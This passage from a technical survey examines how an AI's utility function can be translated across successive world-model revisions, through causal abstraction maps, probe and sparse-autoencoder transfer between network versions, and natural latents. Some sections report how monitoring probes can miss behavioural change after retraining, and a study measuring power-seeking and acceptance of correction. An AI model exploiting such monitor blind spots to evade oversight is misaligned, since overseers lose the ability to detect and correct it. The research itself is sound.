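The algorithm measures each mismatch by its KL divergence for each starting state and minimises the sum. (The printed formula for the readings multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes, so the third item follows the paper's prose.) It searches by simple hill climbing, starting from random maps and keeping changes that reduce the sum. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in t_1.

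In the paper's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
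| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which matches de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do.

The two models simulate each other much less well than this suggests. A step right from the middle cell leads to cell 4, but going through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, against 0.50 for cell 5 and 0.14 for cell 3. No map that keeps the ends in place can be exact, because the old model predicts that it takes three steps to get from the left end to the right end, when it actually takes four. The goal still carries over because it coincides with a sensor reading that both models share.

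### A second revision of the corridor

De Blanc treats only one revision, and suggests that a programmer could specify a whole family of possible models in advance and translate the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. This avoids chains of translations only if the family includes every model the agent will ever adopt.

Suppose instead that the agent discovers a sixth cell and needs a map t_2 from six cells to five. The map described here was built by hand on the pattern of the first, not found by de Blanc's search. Cell 1 goes to cell 1, cell 2 to cell 2, cell 5 to cell 4, and cell 6 to cell 5. Cell 3 goes to cell 2 with probability 1/3 and to cell 3 with probability 2/3. Cell 4 goes to cell 3 with probability 2/3 and to cell 4 with probability 1/3. The table shows the translated utility of each cell, from left to right, for the original goal and for a different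 goal, which is to stand in the third of the four original cells.

| Corridor | Goal: right end | Goal: third of four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 cells | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1, 0 |
| 6 cells | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 0 |

For a single step, acting and then translating differs from translating and then acting by a total variation distance of at most 1/2 under the first map and 1/3 under the second. For the combined map, the distance is at most 2/3, within the additive bound of 5/6. If each revision adds one cell to the corridor in this way, the corridor has 14 cells after ten revisions and the error is 10/11, close to the maximum of 1. Yet the right end is still the only cell with any utility. A large abstraction error can therefore leave a goal unchanged if the error concerns only things the goal doesn't depend on.

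The second goal has no sensor reading of its own, and its utility is spread across many cells. With 14 cells, utility rises in steps of 1/11 from 0 in cell 2 to 1 in cell 13. The agent would now prefer the certainty of being in cell 8, which has a utility of 6/11, to a 50% chance of reaching cell 13, although the original goal gave no utility for being close. The original goal was also ambiguous, because the third of four cells is both next to the right end and two steps from the left end. The map follows the first reading, although no designer chose it.

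### Learning causal abstraction maps

De Blanc writes that the method is ad hoc and not tractable for large models. Three later approaches use causal abstraction. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues start from two complete models and look for the map between them. In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024), Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu present Abs-LiNGAM, an algorithm that learns the map and both models from observations. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025), D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues learn the map from separate observations of each system, without knowing either causal model.

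| Work | Assumed known | What the algorithm minimises | Main test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennaro and colleagues | Both models, and which fine variables belong to each coarse one | Worst Jensen-Shannon distance over interventions, plus a penalty for unused coarse values | Four problems with 4 to 432 possible maps |
| Massidda and colleagues | Many fine observations, and a few cases described in both sets of variables | Squared error of the map on the paired cases | 5 coarse and 25 to 50 fine variables |
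| D'Acunto and colleagues | Each model's distribution, and at least part of the grouping of variables | KL divergence between the coarse distribution and the translated fine one | 12 fine variables and 2, 4 or 6 coarse ones |

Zennaro and colleagues call their approach joint because one map can appear in several squares. In the medical example, the map for pain appears in the square for treatment's effect on pain and in the square for pain's effect on wellbeing, so improving one square may make the other worse. Trying every map is rarely possible. Even t_1, which assigns one of two values of W to each of 121 combinations of pain and mobility, has more than 10^36 candidates. The algorithm therefore lets the entries of each map vary continuously between 0 and 1, adjusts all the maps together by gradient descent, and pushes the entries towards 0 or 1.

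On the four test problems, the researchers found the best map by enumeration and compared it with the learned one. The joint method's maps were an average distance of 0.85 from the best map, on a scale where sending one value to the wrong place adds 2. Solving the squares one after another gave an average distance of 1.45, and solving them independently gave 3.25. The average Jensen-Shannon loss was 0.24 for the joint method, 0.28 for the sequential method and 0.50 for the independent method. Two of the four problems have no map with zero error, so some of this loss is unavoidable.

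When the researchers removed the penalty for unused coarse values in one problem, the loss fell from 0.72 to 0.68, but the distance from the best map rose from 3 to 5. The algorithm had lowered its error by leaving some of the coarse model's values unused. In a chain that carries values, this could mean that no state ever counts as "unwell". People can also give some squares more weight to favour predictions about things they care about. In the only test of this, putting 80% of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer reduced that square's error from 0.28 to 0.25, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

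Zennaro and colleagues also applied the method to two laboratories' data on coating battery electrodes. The task was to predict the mass of the coating at a machine setting missing from one laboratory's training data. Translated data from the other laboratory reduced the mean squared error from 1.86 to 0.22 when that data included the missing setting, and to 1.22 when it didn't.

Abs-LiNGAM needs fewer assumptions about what people already know, but stronger ones about the world. All effects must be linear, the noise must not follow a normal distribution, and there must be no hidden common causes or effects that cancel out. The algorithm has four steps:

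1. It fits a linear map to the paired cases by least squares.
2. It applies the map to all the fine observations, which gives a large set of coarse ones.
3. It infers the coarse causal model from these.
4. It infers the fine model, using the coarse one to exclude possibilities. If pain doesn't affect mobility, for instance, no component of pain may affect a component of mobility.

In 30 simulated runs, Abs-LiNGAM recovered the fine causal graph about as well as a standard algorithm, and faster, once the number of paired cases approached the number of fine variables. With too few, it excluded causal paths that existed. This threshold is expected because a map from 50 variables has 50 unknown weights for each coarse variable, and each paired case supplies one equation. For later links in a chain, an AI could easily produce such cases by running its old and new models on the same observations,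 but the first link requires people to describe cases in their own terms. The simulations measured the quality of the recovered graph and the running time, but not the map's abstraction error.

Massidda and colleagues also prove a condition for checking directly whether a linear map is exact. Each fine variable must affect the other coarse variables in proportion to its weight in its own coarse variable. Total cholesterol fails this test because LDL and HDL have equal weight in it but opposite effects on the heart.

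The semantic embedding approach, like the consistent networks of the previous section, requires that translating the coarse model into the finer one and back gives the original coarse model. D'Acunto and colleagues tested it on normal distributions with linear maps. When the grouping of variables was known, all three of their algorithms made the translated distribution match the coarse one closely. But with 2 coarse variables, the learned weights were often far from the true ones.

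With only 2 coarse variables, there are too few equations to determine the map. A map from 12 fine variables to 2 coarse ones has 12 weights, and the embedding requirement fixes the overall size of each coarse variable's weights, which leaves 10 free. The variances and covariance of the 2 coarse variables give only 3 equations. With 6 coarse variables, there are 21 equations for 6 free weights. Even then, reversing the sign of all the weights gives an equally good fit, so the data don't determine whether a high value of a coarse variable is good or bad. The algorithms also use no data from interventions, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee correct predictions about actions.

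The same paper includes a test on brain scans, with 45 regions as the fine-grained variables. The algorithm recovered a map to 14 larger regions when it was given the grouping. For a map to 8 functional networks, it found the right grouping when there was little uncertainty about it, but made mistakes when there was more.

### Networks of linked models

Some recent methods learn the links among many models at once. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* provides the theory: what can be carried over from one model to another depends on the path of links between them. In *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026) give an algorithm for a special case. The longer paper on such networks by D'Acunto and colleagues extends this work from normal distributions to mixtures of them.

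The algorithm sorts the models by size and first looks for maps between neighbours. If it finds one from M_2 to M_1 and one from M_1 to M_0, it records that M_2 also maps to M_0, without fitting or testing that map separately. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the two maps compose, which is what a study of successive revisions would need to test.

Both papers report experiments with ten models with 2 to 20 variables each, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. With normal distributions and up to 100 random starts per link, the algorithm found nearly all the true links and no false ones. In the chain, though, all 45 pairs of models are linked, so the algorithm could not have found a false one. It can also infer 36 of those links from the 9 between neighbours. The score is based on which links the algorithm finds, and neither paper reports the error of a composed map.

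The test data were also unusually favourable because the researchers generated every model's distribution by embedding the coarsest model in the finer ones. A model with 20 variables therefore contained no variation that the coarsest one lacked. An AI's revisions would add new detail at each step, and the maps would have to discard the right parts of it.

A financial example in the longer paper comes closest to testing composed maps. Five simulated trading agents invest in industries at two levels of detail, and each derives its expectations from the coarsest agent's model. One agent has no direct link to the coarsest one, so its true map is the product of two others. The algorithm recovered every link, with small errors in the weights. D'Acunto and colleagues then compared the portfolios the agents would choose under the true and learned maps.

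The small errors in the learned maps visibly changed one agent's portfolio. Under the true maps, the agent spread 35% of its money equally over three industries and 65% equally over another three. Under the learned maps, it put nearly the same shares into just one industry from each group. The true maps made the industries within a group look identical, so any difference in the learned weights determined which one the agent chose. D'Acunto and colleagues consider the portfolios similar because each group's share hardly changed, but add that the two could perform differently on real market data. If the industries within a group are not identical, the concentrated portfolio is riskier.

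### From these tests to an AI's chain

These experiments show that algorithms can find maps between small models, and they often measure the remaining error. Algorithms can sometimes also detect that no good map exists. In one test with 6 fine and 2 coarse variables, D'Acunto and colleagues tried every possible grouping. The correct grouping reduced the mismatch below 0.0001 when a true abstraction existed, but no grouping brought it below 0.1 when none existed. An AI could use such a failure as a warning that a revision has broken an old concept.

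In most of the tests, the researchers built one model from the other, so they had a true map to score the answer against. With the battery data they had no such map, so they judged the answer by how well it helped with predictions. Human concepts resemble the battery case, since nobody derived them from an AI's model.

Size is another obstacle. The slowest step in the network algorithm for normal distributions takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. With a million variables, each iteration would take about 10^14 times as long as with 20. Neural networks have far more variables than any model in this section, so finding maps into them requires different methods.

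For long chains, the previous section's comparison between direct and composed maps would be easy to add to the existing experiments. Researchers could run it on each of the 36 pairs of non-neighbouring models in the chain, with interventions that were not used to fit either map. To test values as well, they would need to have people rate outcomes described by the finest model, then check whether the composed map ranks those outcomes in the same order.

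## Experiments on neural networks that keep changing

At each layer and each position in a text, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers called activations. None of them is labelled "wellbeing" or "harm", so people have to work out which patterns in the numbers correspond to which concepts. Further training changes the numbers. Several recent experiments test whether a map from patterns to concepts found in one version of a network still works in the next, though most cover only a single revision.

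### Interchange interventions

Researchers test a map between a network and a simpler algorithm using interchange interventions, in which they copy some of the network's activations from one run into another. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces the method to Geiger and colleagues, who later gave it a formal theory.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The answer is yes if the two items are equal in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm could first decide whether each pair is equal and then compare the results. To test whether a network has a variable for "the first pair is equal", researchers run it on one input, copy the activations mapped to this variable, and paste them into a run on another input.

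| Run | Items | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A A B B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the copy | C D E E | No | Yes | No |
| Original with the copy pasted in | A A B B | No (copied) | Yes | The algorithm predicts no |

If the network now answers no, the square commutes for this swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, and guessing gives about 50% on this task.

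A concept can be spread over many neurons, so the map starts with a reversible transformation of the activations, usually a rotation, learned by gradient descent. The map then assigns some of the resulting coordinates to each variable.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for interchange interventions. The proof relies on further assumptions, mainly that every layer retains all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. A complicated enough map can then compute any intermediate value of the algorithm from a layer's activations. It can also supply replacement activations that lead to whichever answer the algorithm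 predicts. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, we learn nothing from its success about how the network reaches its answers.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. In the task with four items, they exceeded 80% on random networks. These scores come from examples that the researchers didn't use to fit the maps, so the maps had not just memorised the answers. One algorithm, which copies the first item and works from that, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggest that the flexible map was too small in this case.

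Linear maps miss any concept that a network encodes non-linearly, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts this way. But if we allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow.

The dilemma is worse for a chain of flexible maps. A chain of linear maps is itself linear, so it is no more flexible than one link. The flexible maps in these experiments are stacks of reversible layers, which get more powerful as they get deeper. For a language model with 410 million parameters, a stack of eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before training began. Stacks of one or two layers did so only later, once the model had learned more. But eight one-layer links compose into an eight-layer stack, so each link can be simple enough to be informative while the whole chain belongs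 to a family of maps that can match an untrained network.

The composed map can be meaningful, because people can fit and test each link separately. It is most likely to be meaningless if a program adjusts all the links together to improve the final match with the human model, since the program can then use the flexibility of every link. A simple control is to repeat the fitting with an untrained network in place of the newest model. If the score is just as high, the original score is no evidence that the chain found the human concepts in the AI.

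### Reusing probes on later models

A linear probe is a simpler map for a single concept. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the concept as present if the sum is above a threshold. Using an old probe unchanged on a new model means assuming that the link between the two models is the identity map, with every activation playing the same role as before.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests still work on a model's successors. The training prompts included pairs that shared alarming words, such as one about killing a person and one about killing a computer process. Tsatsos fitted the probes on four base models, trained mainly to predict text, and applied them to two successors of each. One successor was a chat assistant, and the other was distilled, meaning it was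 trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

The measure was the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°. Changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its scores, which may be why much of this rotation did not lower the AUC.

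The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. A map to a yes/no variable such as W depends on its threshold, so it can change even when the ranking stays the same.

A stable probe may also have measured the wrong thing from the start. On the second set, a classifier given only the prompt text had an AUC of 0.64, and the weakest probe had an AUC of 0.67. That probe may mostly detect whether a request sounds harmful, in which case reusing it would preserve the mistake.

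In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher revision, training chat models on invented documents to give them new beliefs and behaviours. They then tested whether probes fitted on the original models could still tell real people and things from fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. It fell only to 0.75 when they trained the base model instead and added the resulting change to the chat model. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC hardly changed with either method.

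The probes' score on Qwen3-14B may have fallen because the model's encoding of truth changed, because its beliefs changed, or both. After the training, the model put the chance that Harry Potter is real at 55%, up from 1%, so the fall doesn't prove that the probes stopped working. The same ambiguity arose for treated patients with damaged joints, where a better prediction by the AI looked like a translation error.

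Models of different sizes have different activations, so a probe trained on one needs a learned map to work on another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets but failed on those about code and language until the researchers retrained them. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which used unlabelled text to transfer probes between models, found that a better match between the models' activations did not mean better transfer. Minimising a link's overall error is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the concepts people care about.

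### Concepts that the network reads but doesn't use

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that it affects what the network does. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probe results with the models' own answers for six base models and their post-trained assistant versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

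Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether statements were true, including negated ones. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training.

Laubrock also copied activations between two versions of a model, an interchange intervention across revisions instead of inputs. From the middle layers onwards, the activations that carried the change were at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and computes its answer. In another experiment, 2,000 extra training examples with correct labels for news texts improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material but reversed them on chat messages, while the probes on the texts themselves changed little.

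In a chain, a map can therefore still correctly locate "harmful" after the AI starts to act on the concept differently. An AI that chooses actions by computing translated utility would still use the concept as intended. But if people use the chain only to monitor a network that chooses actions in some other way, the network's behaviour may change without the probes revealing it.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models on mathematics or programming and measured the side effects on traits closer to values, such as refusing harmful requests, seeking power and accepting correction. Training the models to imitate worked examples changed their alignment scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, up or down, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, changed them by 1.5.

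For seven concepts, they also measured the distance between the average activations for opposite behaviours, such as seeking power and not seeking it. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. In one model, the distance for refusal shrank to 0.87 of its original value. A shrinking distance resembles the way probabilistic maps flatten utility, since a fixed scale would understate the difference between the two behaviours.

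Elcock and colleagues measured the distance again in each model, so they didn't test whether the old directions still worked. They found that activations kept moving away from those of the original model even when behaviour partly recovered. A return to the old behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an old map is accurate again.

### Feature dictionaries

A probe finds only a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of thousands of features and approximates the network's activations at any one time as a sum of a few of them. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The labelled dictionary maps activations to readable variables.

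In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) kept a dictionary fixed while training a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on several tasks. The table shows the results for a late layer during training on logical inference. A similarity of 1 means the direction is the same as before training.

| Training examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|
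| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The features change much more than the activations. One likely reason is that each feature is zero below a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off, just as a small change in pain can switch W. The drift also continues throughout training, with no sign of levelling off.

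An average over all features doesn't show whether the ones people care about have changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training a larger model on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that tracking how existing features drift may explain more than searching for new ones. According to Tsatsos, they found that dictionaries from base models reconstruct the activations of chat models 7% to 8% worse, and that the old features remain relevant but activate in different patterns. Tsatsos also cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that a dictionary transferred almost perfectly to the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly to that of Gemma v1 2B.

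Training a new dictionary for each version is also a problem because dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, which makes matching them error-prone (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026). A chain built from separate dictionaries could therefore accumulate errors even if the network never changed.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several versions at once. Each feature has a single level of activity for a given input but a separate direction in each version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes how researchers use the lengths of these directions for model diffing (comparing models). If the lengths in two versions are about equal, the versions share the feature, and if one length is close to zero, the feature belongs only to the other version.

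This test can give false positives. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the standard training method often marks a concept as new when both versions contain it. A different training rule greatly reduced the problem. An AI that used crosscoders to detect broken concepts would need a similar correction, or it might discard links that still work.

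*SharedSAE* (2026) shows that several language models can share one dictionary. A shared dictionary resembles the common finer model from the calculations on values, because it describes every version in the same terms, so abstractions don't need to be composed across versions. But each new version still has to be fitted to the dictionary, and the fitting can introduce errors.

### Features that split or get absorbed

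Larger dictionaries can split the features of smaller ones into more specific features, and they also add features for new concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. It also cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

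Splitting alone does little harm to a chain, because a map can define "punctuation" as any of the three new features. Absorption is harder to notice. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a feature for words that start with S that stays off for the word "short". Training rewards a dictionary for using few features at a time, so a feature for "short" can include the information that the word starts with S, and the general feature can stay off.

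*A is for Absorption* (2024) found more feature absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%.

Suppose a utility function subtracts a point whenever the feature "someone is in pain" is active. A larger dictionary then adds a feature for migraines, which absorbs part of the old one. The pain feature keeps its label and still activates for broken legs and toothache, but not for migraines, so the utility function no longer subtracts a point for them. A map that checks both features would fix this, but someone has to notice the gap first.

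In these experiments, the dictionary grows while the network stays the same, so the changes in the concepts come from the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that this is partly avoidable. In a small network trained on a task with a known number of meaningful features, a strong enough penalty on feature activity stopped the feature count from rising as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, features kept splitting. Nobody knows the right number of features for human values, so choosing the penalty would be harder there.

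### More than one revision

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained each crosscoder on three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a single training run. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would harm the model's grammar and how this effect was divided among the checkpoints. The features below come from a model with a billion parameters.

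| Feature | After 1 billion words or word parts | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The feature for "man" matters at the first and last checkpoints but hardly at all in between. If every link in a chain had to preserve the feature's role in grammar, the chain would break at the middle checkpoint, even though comparing the first and last directly would show the feature in both. Composition can therefore lose a concept that the newest model still has. Keeping older models available would let people look for that concept again.

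Old probes might also fail gradually. Tsatsos gives a formula for simple cases in which a probe loses accuracy only because the relevant direction has turned. Suppose a newly trained probe would always have an AUC of 0.92, and each revision turns the direction by 30°. If every turn is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the AUC of the original probe falls to 0.63 after ten revisions. If all the turns are in the same plane, the original probe does no better than chance after three revisions and ranks prompts backwards after six. The real probes lost less than the formula predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation between the two classes after one distillation. At those rates, the AUC after ten revisions would be between 0.65 and 0.87, so a good result after one revision is weak evidence that a probe will still work well after ten.

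A chain could do better by learning a new linear link at each revision to correct for the latest turn. Researchers could test this on models with public checkpoints by composing the links and using the composed map for interchange interventions on the last checkpoint. No published study seems to have done this. Sutter and colleagues study many checkpoints but appear to fit a new map at each one. *From Weights to Features* (2026) trains a model on a series of tasks and measures how its features drift, but it compares each version directly with the original.

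These studies also do not carry a human utility function through the revisions. Their concepts are mostly grammar, truth, authorship and harmful requests, which researchers can label. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows models' stances on subjects such as immigration through several stages of training, but it measures them from the models' written answers. It uses "value drift" to mean a change in the model's own opinions, which can happen even if every map back to the human model is perfect.

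## Should values stay tied to the original human model?

A perfect chain of abstractions would let an AI keep serving human values exactly as people stated them in M_0, including any mistakes. The mathematics doesn't determine whether people should want that. Some writers would keep M_0 as the standard, while others expect values to change as understanding grows.

### Keeping the original model as the judge

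The most conservative policy lets an AI predict with whatever model works best but requires it to evaluate every outcome in terms of M_0. De Blanc's method does this for one revision, and a composed chain extends it to many. Under this policy, an AI is hard to argue out of its values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth, which would leave those values unjustified. These arguments are very controversial, but even an unsound one might lead an AI to change its values, unless the AI always evaluates outcomes in terms of M_0.

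Some of the arguments may be sound, though. Dale and Saad list versions that target only particular values, such as retribution or the preference for our own species. If one of these is right, a permanent M_0 preserves the mistaken value. They add that slightly mistaken values may still lead to tolerable outcomes, but an AI that faithfully serves deeply mistaken ones could cause a moral catastrophe.

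A discussion of *The Pointers Problem* raised a harder case than the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a people justify almost everything they do by saying that it makes the spirits of their ancestors happy. They look after the old, tend graves and burn part of each harvest as an offering. An AI's new model contains no spirits. If the map sends every state to "no happy ancestors", all actions have the same utility and the AI has no reason to help these people with anything. The people themselves might react in several ways:

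- They could give up all three customs.
- They could keep all three and value them for their own sake.
- They could keep them as a way to honour the ancestors' memory.
- They could keep most of what they valued but stop burning food.

M_0 doesn't determine which reaction is right, because in M_0 the spirits exist. So the conservative policy gives no useful guidance when a revision removes the thing the other values depend on.

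### What human values refer to

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that the human model can't simply serve as the judge. An AI that uses the human model may make wrong predictions, but a better model may not contain the variables on which human utility depends. The "pointers problem" is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to those in the human model, and to say what "correspond" means.

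Asking people doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI learns from how people rank pictures of possible worlds, and a genocide in one world shows up only in news photographs of mass graves, the AI may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions also fails, because they can't predict all the consequences and some actions have no place in their model. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fit into the model of premodern thinkers. Nor can the AI learn from people's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

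On this view, a good map preserves what people were referring to, even if they described it wrongly. Suppose a village wants to protect "the great fish of the bay", which are in fact whales. A good map would link the villagers' concept to the whales, even though no fish fits their description. Wentworth thinks that many human concepts have a referent of this kind. Trees, for instance, form a repeating pattern that even an alien could notice, so an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably have no referent, so the problem has no solution for them.

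### Natural latents

If every good model contained the same concepts, an AI could translate directly between M_0 and M_n, without long chains. The idea that good models share concepts is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should converge on them.

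Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when such a translation must exist. A latent variable is one that a model infers instead of observing. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have models with different latent variables but the same two observed quantities, X_1 and X_2. The result involves three conditions:

1. **Agreement.** Both models give X_1 and X_2 the same probabilities.
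2. **Mediation.** Once an agent's latent variable is known, X_1 and X_2 are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. This must hold for both agents.
3. **Redundancy.** Alice's latent can be worked out from X_1 alone, and also from X_2 alone.

Suppose X_1 and X_2 are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. Temperature approximately satisfies mediation, because the two parts share almost no other information, and redundancy, because either part is enough to estimate it. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

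Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f_1(X_1) and also some function f_2(X_2). By mediation, X_1 and X_2 are independent given Bob's latent, so f_1(X_1) and f_2(X_2) are too. Since these are always equal, neither can vary once Bob's latent is known, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Conversely, Bob might use X_1 or X_2 itself as his latent, since either one satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of each, which is redundancy.

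The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch predicts the first batch's majority with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within 0.12 bits, which is twice the prediction error plus the mediation error (zero here).

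This bound depends on how redundant the human concept is and on how well the newest model satisfies mediation, but not on the number of revisions. If M_100 still accounts for everything that the same two observables have in common, it determines the human concept just as well as M_2 did. The proof doesn't require the human concept to satisfy mediation.

The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't identify it, so someone still has to find the right function. In the house with two identical rooms, the temperatures of both rooms may be functions of the AI's variables, but the AI can still heat the wrong room.

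The agreement condition is also a problem for a learning AI, whose revisions often change its predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe two agents who watch a channel with a million bits each of input and output. One is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2^-50. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits, because one agent's latent is the whole message and the other's is empty.

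Commenters replied that these agents do expect very different worlds. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two models supports this, since it is almost 1, its maximum, so they would never count as close in a chain that limits this distance. But an agent can quickly move from one model to the other. If it expects noise and sees the output match the input for 60 bits, it should switch to the other hypothesis, and then it needs a completely different latent. Wentworth and Lorell found one way of constructing latents that carries over better between similar models, but its error bound grows with the number of variables.

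An AI's actions can also destroy a natural latent. In the earlier example, wellbeing was an exact natural latent as long as treatment was the only available action, because pain and mood each revealed it and had nothing else in common. The theorem stops applying once the AI finds that it can also give the sedative. The sedative lowers both pain and mood, which breaks the redundancy, because low pain indicates that the patient is well and low mood indicates the opposite.

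Researchers also disagree about whether values are the sort of concept on which minds converge. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives perhaps 10–20% weight to the view that AIs will use concepts fundamentally alien to humans, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable if that view is correct. Yudkowsky replied that an AI may well share our concept of an electron, but that human values are "heavily reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand".

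Another commenter answered that an AI has to represent what people value to predict their behaviour. This wouldn't make the AI share those values, but a chain needs only the representation, because the chain supplies the utility function separately. The mathematics can't settle the matter until someone applies it to more concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises work on natural latents for having too few examples and tying them too loosely to the formal conditions.

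### Values that change with understanding

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that many human values would survive a much better model of the world. In *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, Ngo considers someone who disapproves of betting and then learns to see every action under uncertainty as a bet. "Not betting" is now hard to endorse, because it rules out everything. Ngo suspects that many values would be similarly hard to keep, since they began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as proxies for reproductive success.

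One commenter objected that betting is still a good category, because buying groceries has low risk and moderate reward, while betting has high risk and high reward. In terms of a chain of abstractions, the new model treats risk as a matter of degree, so the map back to "betting" needs a threshold. As with pain, the concept remains usable, but someone has to decide where to set the threshold.

Another reply was that a change of model changes beliefs but not values. A child who comes home expecting a cake and finds that nobody baked it still values cake, but has learned that the world contains less of it. Similarly, people still value one another after they stop believing in immortal souls. On this view, a believer who loses faith either valued something that does exist, such as a sense of purpose, or finds that the world is worth less than it seemed.

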